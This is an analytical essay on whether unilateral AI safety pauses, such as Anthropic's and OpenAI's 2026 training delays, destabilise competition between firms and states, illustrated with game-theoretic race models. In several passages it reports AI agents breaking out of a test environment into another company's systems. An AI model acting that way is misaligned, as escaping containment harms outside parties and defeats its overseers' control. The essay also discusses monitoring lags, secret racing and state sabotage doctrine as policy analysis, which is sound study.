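# Do unilateral AI safety actions destabilise competition between developers and between states?

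## What counts as a unilateral safety action and as a destabilised balance

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would not start training its next AI model before January, so that it could improve its safety and security first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral", since no rival had agreed to do the same in return.

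Rivals might follow a unilateral safety action, ignore it, or take it as a chance to get ahead, and foreign governments might draw their own conclusions from it. Executives, officials and researchers disagree about how such actions affect competition, partly because they use the same words for different things.

A *unilateral safety action* is a halt, delay, withdrawal or seizure of an AI system, justified by safety and taken without a matching commitment from rivals. A *pause* stops some or all training or release for a limited time. *Pacing* means slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. *Racing* means developing as fast as possible regardless of safety. Amodei wants pacing, but he considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic's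 delay is thus a pause of one training run by a company that opposes a general pause.

### Four types of act

The acts differ in who does the stopping and in whose system stops.

1. A developer stops training. Anthropic's delay is one example. OpenAI, its closest competitor, paused part of its own training in August 2026.
2. A developer withholds a finished model. In June 2026, as Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got the same model under the name Claude Fable 5, behind filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker one.
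3. A government halts or takes over a developer's system. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both of those models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July.
4. A state acts against another state's project. The best-known version is a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, summarise as deterrence by threat: each state stands ready to sabotage a rival's destabilising AI project.

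Some cases don't fit neatly into one type. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in the summer of 2026 at the government's request, but under protest. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements and finds no legal power behind it. Formally, the developer withheld the model, but it is hard to describe the delay as its own initiative.

Each type of action puts a different party at a disadvantage. A developer that stops its own training or holds back its own model disadvantages itself and gives its rivals time. A government that halts a domestic developer harms that company and helps its competitors, including foreign ones. Sabotage harms the rival and gives it a grievance. Because of these differences, the actions probably don't all have the same effect on competition.

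### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a *frontier model*, one at or near the highest capability yet reached. In *pretraining*, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Post-training* then refines the result. One of its main methods is *reinforcement learning*, in which the developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. In mathematics and programming, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. The developer can then deploy the model internally, for its own staff, or externally, for customers. Release gives outsiders access to the model, either through the company's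 servers or as a file that anyone can download. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but nobody can recall downloaded copies.

A pause may affect only one of these stages. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a response that included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training continued. The trade outlet eWeek, in *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, called the pause narrower than the word implies, which seems fair.

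Anthropic's November delay is close to the reverse, because it postpones pretraining while models already trained continue to reach customers. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both came out on 9 November. The choice of stage matters because a company can postpone pretraining and still improve its models in other ways. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models larger. In their work on what governments would need for a halt, Barnett and colleagues treat restrictions on training, post-training and *inference* (running a finished model) as separate capacities, because a limit on training does little about a dangerous model that already exists.

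A company that withholds a model from the market can still use it internally to make progress. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a claim by analysts at SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it off the market, and used it to generate training data that significantly improved a smaller model. One of Anthropic's November measures addresses this kind of internal use. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies.

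### Two balances

Companies compete with each other, and so do states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the race, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia as the signatories of a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. Those six are a reasonable list of the main American competitors, though the writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have pulled ahead of the rest. Among states, the most important balance is between the United States and China.

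In either balance, the actor with the more capable AI is the *leader*, the one behind is the *follower*, and the distance between them, usually given in months, is the *lead*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. The delay is at least six weeks, which is nearly half of a three-month domestic lead and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. These fractions are upper-end guesses at how much of each lead would be lost, since a late start to pretraining need not push back everything else by the same amount.

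Many people in the industry describe both balances as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, applied the label to a petition by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, who wrote that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single company from slowing alone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that each company controls only its own pace, so one that pauses alone may lose its place without making the world safer. The paper also cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Such large commitments make a long pause difficult.

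*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes the parallel point for states that a government that restrains its own industry is exposed to progress abroad. The two balances also affect each other. If the leading American company slows down and its American rivals do not, the national lead over China may hardly change. If they all slow together, there is less danger to the balance between developers but more concern about the balance between states. According to *Who Can Say No?*, Amodei acknowledges that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can pace themselves.

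### A shift is not yet destabilisation

Almost any pause causes a *shift*, a change in who is ahead or by how much. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, as quoted by Tech Trenches. An action *destabilises* the balance if it gives rivals a stronger reason to speed up, cut safety, attack or seize. People on both sides of the debate often confuse the two, and much of the case against acting alone consists of showing a shift and assuming that it is destabilising.

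A shift in the balance can even calm competition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models profit-seeking firms, describes a pattern of play in which the leader goes a certain distance past what is safe, then waits until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing. Once the firms are level and the leader has lost its whole advantage, both pause, provided they have not gone too far beyond the safe point.

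A balance can also become less stable when neither side has moved relative to the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers two powers that have both stopped at the same frontier and kept their word. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project would need less and less time to reach that frontier, and both powers have more reason to be nervous each month.

Three signs would show from outside that an act had destabilised a balance.

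Rivals might speed up by bringing forward training runs or releases, or by buying more chips than they had planned. Their actions have to be compared with their earlier plans because these companies expand all the time. In August 2026 the trade site PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The headline describes two things happening at once, which is no evidence that Meta accelerated because OpenAI slowed.

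Rivals might cut safety by shortening testing, weakening safeguards or abandoning commitments. Competition can plausibly cause such cuts without anyone pausing. Reuters noted in *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI had significantly sped up its vetting of new models over the previous few years as competition intensified. Blaming a particular pause for such a cut would require evidence that the cut went beyond that trend.

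Someone might also gain a reason to strike or seize. This sign is the hardest to detect, because a state planning *preventive sabotage*, which means disabling a rival's project before it yields a decisive advantage, would be unlikely to announce it. Threats, new legal powers and published doctrine are the closest there is to visible evidence.

The opposite sign is *matching*, when a rival adopts the same restraint in response to the first mover's. It is also easy to infer wrongly. Anthropic disclosed a training pause of several weeks shortly after OpenAI disclosed its own, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes a commentator who wondered whether the employees' petition had worked. But each company was reacting to incidents with its own models and might well have paused even if the other had not.

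### Mixed motives

Those who acted on safety in 2026 usually had other interests at stake too. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's essay. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company had already disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and had listed this among the risks to the business. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic presented the same fact to two audiences, first as a risk and then as leadership. It concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal danger, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but a stock index was adding them that same day, so the rise is weak evidence of the essay's effect. The early disclosure also counts against the view that Anthropic wanted only applause, since a company with that aim would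 not have first reported the delay as a risk.

Safety motives also mix with national rivalry. In his first essay on pacing, in September, Amodei argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that he backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips. A person can hold both views in good faith, but a reader in Beijing has little reason to assume that he does. The government's order of 12 June is open to similar doubt. Perez writes that officials cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow, already known, and no worse than what other public models allowed.

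An act alone rarely shows whether a developer took it for safety reasons. SemiAnalysis wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and that Anthropic used it to improve a smaller model. Understanding AI added that a company has little reason to sell a large model once a much cheaper one can do most of the same work. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Anthropic and the other leading developers were disappointed with their recent large training runs, and that the release of Claude 3.5 Opus had been delayed. If Anthropic had said it was holding the model back for safety, outsiders would have struggled to prove otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes makes a real sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced into a decision in ways that are not obvious.

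A unilateral action counts as a safety action if whoever takes it justifies it on safety grounds. If others dispute that justification, an account of the action should include the dispute. Requiring a pure motive would leave almost nothing to study. It would also miss how competition works, because rivals respond to the action and to what they believe about it, and neither depends on what the chief executive privately intended.

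### What the evidence can bear

Formal models show exactly what follows from stated assumptions and which of those assumptions the answer depends on. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one company cuts its research to the level that would be best for all the companies jointly, its rivals slow only part of the way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two states, finds that a pause becomes rational in more situations when neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible. These models cannot show that real executives and heads of state have the payoffs the models assume.

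Strategic arguments, such as those for and against MAIM, can account for factors that formal models leave out, including fear, error and domestic politics. But they remain untested until someone acts on them, and the first attempt could be very harmful.

The 2026 cases are real but few and recent, and nobody can observe how rivals would have behaved without them. Most of the details also come from the companies. OpenAI did not answer Reuters' question about when its two-week slowdown had begun, and no outsider saw Anthropic's original November date. Rivals also face a *monitoring lag*, the delay before they can see what a developer has built internally, so they may be responding to a pause they cannot confirm. *Embedded evaluators*, independent assessors with employee-like access to an AI company, could narrow this gap. Anthropic says it has begun working with some.

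Public statements are easy to make, and they show what a speaker wants others to believe. All six companies signed the White House accord, but in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* it does nothing to slow the race, because each company can still choose how much research to do. A statement is better evidence when it can be compared with the speaker's conduct.

Historical cases have known outcomes, but they involve different technologies. *Who Can Say No?* notes that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, which shows that bitter rivals can check one another. But those inspections rested on an agreement, so they are weak evidence about what happens when one side stops alone. Missiles are also much easier to count than training runs.

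## Game models of rival developers when one slows down

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose once whether to pause or race, without knowing the other's choice. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

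Racing earns A one point more than pausing, whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which many people in the industry think they are in. In this game, a company that has just seen its rival pause does better by racing than by pausing too.

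Now suppose that racing while the other company pauses is risky enough to lower the racer's payoff from 4 to 2. A then does better to pause if B pauses (3 rather than 2), but still does better to race if B races (1 rather than 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game. Both companies pausing and both companies racing are now *equilibria*, meaning that neither company gains by changing its choice alone. A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B to pause. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should pause when p is above one half.

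A disaster that hits everyone should lower every payoff in which somebody races. Suppose it lowers each company's payoff by d whenever at least one of them races. The lone racer then gets 4 − d, two racers get 1 − d each and the lone pauser gets −d. A now does better by pausing when p is above 1/d, a threshold that is still one half when d is 2 but falls to one tenth when d is 10. But if B is certain to race, A does better by exactly one point if it races too, however large d is, because the disaster happens either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a fuller model, where a shared catastrophe of any size fails to deter players from racing.

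That result depends on the assumption that a disaster is as likely with one developer racing as with two. If A's pause lowers the risk even while B races, A gains some safety by pausing. The models below differ on whether a pause by one developer lowers the risk.

They also depend on which of the two games describes the real situation, which is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing is not in an actor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of disaster. That seems the right way to present the question, since people who think disaster very unlikely are in a different game from people who think it likely.

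### Races in which everyone chooses once

Formal models of AI races begin with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

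A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for *enmity*. At an enmity of 0 a team does not care who wins, while at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, so skimping on safety gains a team little when μ is large.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give full safety and no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak will take risks with safety. If all capabilities are public, the risk rises to 42 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will do the same. With five teams, the risks in these three cases are 60, 67 and 67 per cent. They are higher because a team's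 carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and each of five equal teams expects to win only a fifth of the time.

Adding teams reduces the danger when capabilities are private and matter a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a capability importance (μ) of 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five.

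Teams in this model cannot pause or respond to a rival's restraint, but the public case is still relevant to unilateral action. In that case, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.6 picks a safety level of 0.6, and a leader that has given away half of that lead picks 0.3. A pause that uses up the lead therefore makes the leader less careful afterwards, unless it also makes the teams less hostile. Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. Announcements are also a problem. When Amodei said in October that Anthropic had lost much of its lead, he also told its rivals that they were close.

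In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the contestant with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. The paper is about states, but the structure of its model carries over to companies. Its extra term, *decisiveness*, measures how much a small advantage in performance improves the odds of winning. A contestant with a performance lead of 0.5 wins 73 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 2 and 99 per cent of the time when it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues for public information.

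More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Once luck affects who wins, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two above a decisiveness of 6. Below that, openness mainly shows contestants that they are far apart, so they compete less. Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of mass-producing missiles, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

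A developer that pauses and discloses its progress might calm a race decided mostly by luck but intensify one in which a lead of a few weeks decides the winner. Nobody has measured how decisive a small lead is in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be highly decisive when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which describes successive AI models fairly well. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, because each side then leaves more of the safety work to the other.

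In both of these models, safety directly reduces performance. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give each firm a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms moves spending towards speed and raises the risk. They also find that firms expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) only when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), from the policy school where two of the three work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is the same reasoning as in the two-by-two game with a shared cost.

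The school's account also includes the most hopeful claim in this literature for a firm considering acting alone. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down in response, and all of them can end up better off. This result depends on the commitment being convincing. Anthropic's delay is a much weaker commitment than the one in the model, because it runs only until January and the company can end it at any time.

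*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models a game in which players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology before using it to compete with one another. In every equilibrium without randomised choices, all players choose the same level of restrictions, even if they weigh winning against catastrophe differently. A developer that cares more about catastrophe than its rivals would then end up no safer than they are.

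### Firms that can respond to each other

A pause matters mainly because of how rivals respond, and a model in which everyone moves only once can't show those responses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's changes.

1. Each firm picks a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed.
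2. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1. A firm that keeps level with the threshold moves at speed g, which is the model's version of pacing.
3. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a shared hazard of disaster, which never falls and may grow as the gap widens. Disaster ends both firms' profits for good. At or below the threshold there is no risk.
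4. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α (alpha). Each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate, β (beta). If both advance together, both firms' profits grow at α − β.

The hazard can change as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as one number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard at which an endless race, starting from the threshold, would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. Two cutoffs for this number separate three regimes.

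The lower cutoff comes from the case where both firms are level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, they run no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β). If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the firms may not survive to collect them. Racing therefore adds growth of (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective hazard is below that figure, each firm prefers an endless race to a mutual slowdown, even one its rival would honour forever.

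The upper cutoff is the effective hazard above which the leader does better by slowing down, even if its rival keeps racing. The leader loses (1 − g)α by slowing from speed 1 to g, where α is the value of each unit of its own capability. The rival's progress hurts the leader at the rate β whether or not the leader slows, so β does not affect the choice and the cutoff is (1 − g)α.

The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β. The more a firm suffers from its rival's progress, the wider the range of risks in which the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

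In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Stable patterns | A slowdown by the leader alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Loses |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Loses if the rival keeps racing, can pay if the rival paces once it has caught up |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not endless racing | Pays for a short time even if the rival keeps racing |

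The effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle regime, and the discount rate is 3. The leader starts on the safety threshold with a small lead of 0.1. If it drops to half speed while the follower keeps racing, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. During that time, the leader's profits stay flat because its own progress raises them at a rate of 1 and the follower's progress lowers them at the same rate.

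If the leader slows down and both firms then race, its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. The leader gains a brief period of safety but gives up its lead. It should therefore not slow down against a rival that always races.

If the follower paces once it has drawn level, both firms then move along the threshold without risk, and their future is worth 0.4 instead of 0.3448. By the paper's formulas, the leader's whole slowdown is then worth about 0.370, or 7 per cent more than racing. Only the rival's later behaviour differs between the two cases, which is why arguments about whether unilateral pauses "work" are often inconclusive when they leave out the rival's reply.

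Here the leader loses much less if the rival ignores its slowdown than it gains if the rival matches it. On a simple weighing of these payoffs, a leader would do better to slow down if it thought the rival was more than about 17 per cent likely to pace after catching up, whereas the two-by-two game required even odds. The threshold is low because the lead is small. If the lead were 0.3 instead of 0.1, slowing down at once would be worth less than racing even if the rival were certain to pace afterwards, because the leader would spend too long losing its advantage.

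In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits from their lead at every moment and the race never ends, so a bigger lead gives the leader more to lose by waiting. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the reverse because their race has a finish line. A team far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win, so a big lead makes it safer. The AI business of 2026 looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, with customers paying every month for whichever product is best. People who expect the first superintelligent system to settle everything will prefer Armstrong and colleagues' model.

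Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains from slowing down even if its rival doesn't cooperate. With the effective hazard in the example raised to 1.1, slowing until the follower catches up and then racing is worth 0.3274 to the leader, compared with 0.3226 for racing from the start. The period at the threshold is safe, and at this hazard that safety is worth more than the lead. In this model the more capable firm alone determines the hazard, so the leader's slowdown improves safety only until the follower overtakes, and a slowdown by the follower alone doesn't improve safety at any hazard.

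The numbers don't show where the real industry stands, because Fudenberg and Koh chose the hazard to fall between the cutoffs. The directions of the effects are more useful. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. For instance, if the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and a lone slowdown then leaves the leader better off instead of worse off.

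The model is also poorly suited to studying the fear that a leader's pause will provoke its rival to speed up, because the follower already races at full speed whenever it is behind. A pause in this model can still cause a shift, lead to matching or be wasted.

### What a rival cannot see

The models so far assume that each firm sees the other's speed at once. In reality rivals face a monitoring lag, so a firm may secretly race while claiming to be pacing, or may stop without its rival noticing right away.

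*Cooperating against Catastrophe* deals with secret racing. Each firm paces until it finds that the other has raced, then races forever. If detection lags by L, a firm can race unseen for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). It keeps that lead for good because both firms then race at the same top speed.

If the example's numbers stay the same but the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, honest pacing is worth 0.4. With almost no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, so no firm would try it. The value of cheating rises to 0.382 at a lag of 0.3 and equals that of pacing at about 0.61, beyond which pacing fails. In the lower regime, pacing fails at any lag. When the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at any lag because the danger alone deters cheating. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium however short the lag, so better monitoring makes pacing possible but not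 certain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the lag.

The model assumes that a hidden system brings neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. This simplification looks wrong for 2026, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, which shows that hidden systems can already do harm. If the model included this danger, secret racing would be less attractive to a firm that understood it, and the secrecy would be worse for everybody else.

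The second kind of trouble appears in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists. In its model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never start again. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep benefiting from what they have built.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, a unilateral stop can end the race. Past a certain level of capability, a firm left racing alone prefers to stop too, because one more step adds more risk than profit. Knowing this, the first firm can stop and count on being followed, and in every equilibrium the frontier halts at or before that level. Competition does raise this upper limit. In one example, where firms compete for shares of a prize, it rises from about 1.0 to about 3.5 units of capability.

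The same stop may fail if news of it is delayed. The firm that stopped stays where it is while its rival, unaware of the stop, keeps taking its customers and adding to the danger. If news travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When news travels faster, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second because it can keep profiting until it has confirmed the other's stop.

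Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. If trust is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. Greater transparency can do harm when trust is moderate. Faster news makes it more attractive to wait for proof before stopping, so a modest improvement in monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both firms would have stopped at once, although a larger improvement restores it.

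For a company considering a unilateral pause, this suggests that rivals must see the pause quickly and believe that it will last. Unlike a permanent stop, an ordinary pause leaves rivals unsure how long it will last. But the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can restart whenever they choose and still coordinate their pace, because the threat of a renewed race deters them from defecting. Reversible restraint can therefore hold if each side can check on the other.

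### More firms, safety work and disputed danger

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms. They note that the argument for stopping in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more than two, as long as each firm sees every stop. The last firm still racing would want to stop. The second-to-last knows this, so it would want to stop too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. But the industry has at least five serious American competitors, so the first firm to stop would have to trust several others to reason this way.

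*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies, each of which devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research and adds its own portion of the industry's hazard. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that is better than human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it takes 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between the two cases is more informative than the levels.

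Every company adds to the hazard in this model, so one company's slowdown reduces the risk even if nobody follows. If one of the three adopts the slow pace of the common rule and the other two carry on as before, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 61 per cent by the paper's formula. In the paper's own simulation, the rivals also slow down partially, which lowers the risk further, but the total reduction is still far smaller than under a common rule.

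A small act of restraint by one company can make its rivals slow down or speed up, depending on how many companies there are and how large the prize for winning is. The prize is measured against a company's stake, which is the value it keeps without the prize. With N companies, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the stake, and speed up if it is less. With two companies this threshold is zero, so the other one always slows down. The threshold is 3 times the stake with three companies, 8 times with four and 15 times with five.

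When one company holds back, each rival's chance of winning goes up. If the prize is huge, a rival with better odds has more to lose in a disaster and relatively less left to win, so it slows down. If there are many companies and the prize is modest, each starts with poor odds, and a competitor's restraint makes extra speed more rewarding for the others, so they speed up. This is the clearest case in these models of a unilateral safety action that destabilises competition, and a two-firm version of the model would not show it. It also qualifies the claim by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that competitors should respond to a committed slowdown by slowing. The formula holds only near the point where all companies move at the same speed. In the three-company calibration, rivals don't respond to small restraint, but they slow down in response to larger restraint.

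Companies also race harder when there are more of them. In the same calibration, the risk is 53 per cent with two racing companies and 81 per cent with four or five. A company in the three-way race accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, whereas the industry as a whole would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Nearly all of the difference comes from competition for the prize. A company that slows alone therefore faces rivals with strong commercial reasons to carry on, even if they agree about the danger.

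*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that safety progress raises the threshold at a speed g that doesn't depend on what the firms do. If a pause speeds up safety work, as Anthropic says its delay is meant to, and rivals can use the results, the pause raises g and makes pacing easier to sustain. In that case the model is too pessimistic about the pause. It may be too optimistic if safety work requires studying more capable AI systems.

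Better safety can also encourage companies to move faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models what happens when every company must raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power. The companies respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, using computing power that had served customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to about 54 per cent, but the faster race offsets part of the safety benefit. Rivals may also speed up if one company spends its pause on safety research and publishes what it learns.

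Finally, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on the hazard, unlike real developers. The leader might put the effective hazard at 1.1 and slow down by itself, while a follower that put it at 0.3 would catch up and keep racing. Reassurance would not change the follower's mind, because by its own estimate racing beats even a slowdown that everyone honours. Better monitoring would not help either, because the follower can already see what the leader is doing and thinks the leader is mistaken. But a developer that stops because of something it saw in its own AI model could show rivals that evidence and move their estimate of the hazard across a cutoff. None of these game models includes that possibility, and it may be the best reason for a company to explain a pause in detail.

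## Models of rival states deciding whether to stop

Fudenberg and Koh derived the results of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* for firms, but they think these might also apply to competition between the United States and China. However, states have additional reasons to keep going. A government can order every developer on its territory to slow down, but no authority can order both countries to do so. While a company that falls behind loses customers, a state may fear for its independence because its rival can turn a lead in AI into military power.

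American officials talk openly about both fears. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, quotes Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who told the military that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, whose goals don't quite match those of its users.

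*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the fear of falling behind by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses while its rival continues therefore becomes steadily less secure. This result is mostly assumed, because the formula has no term for the catastrophe that a pause is meant to prevent. The models below include such a term.

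### A choice between pausing and racing

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and six colleagues model two states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

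Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. If it races, its safety level is 0.85, so there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins; if it pauses, its safety level is 1 and there is no risk if it wins. The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, many of whom put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10 per cent or more. The payoffs are as follows.

- A state that wins safely gets 1.
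- A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- A catastrophe costs each state C, whoever caused it. C can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than defeat.

A state's chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the states, whether each races or pauses, and σ (sigma), the uncertainty about how much capability superintelligence requires. A state that pauses loses the equivalent of 0.15 units of capability. When σ is 0.1 and the states are equally capable, each wins half the time if both make the same choice, but if only one pauses, the other wins 82 per cent of the time.

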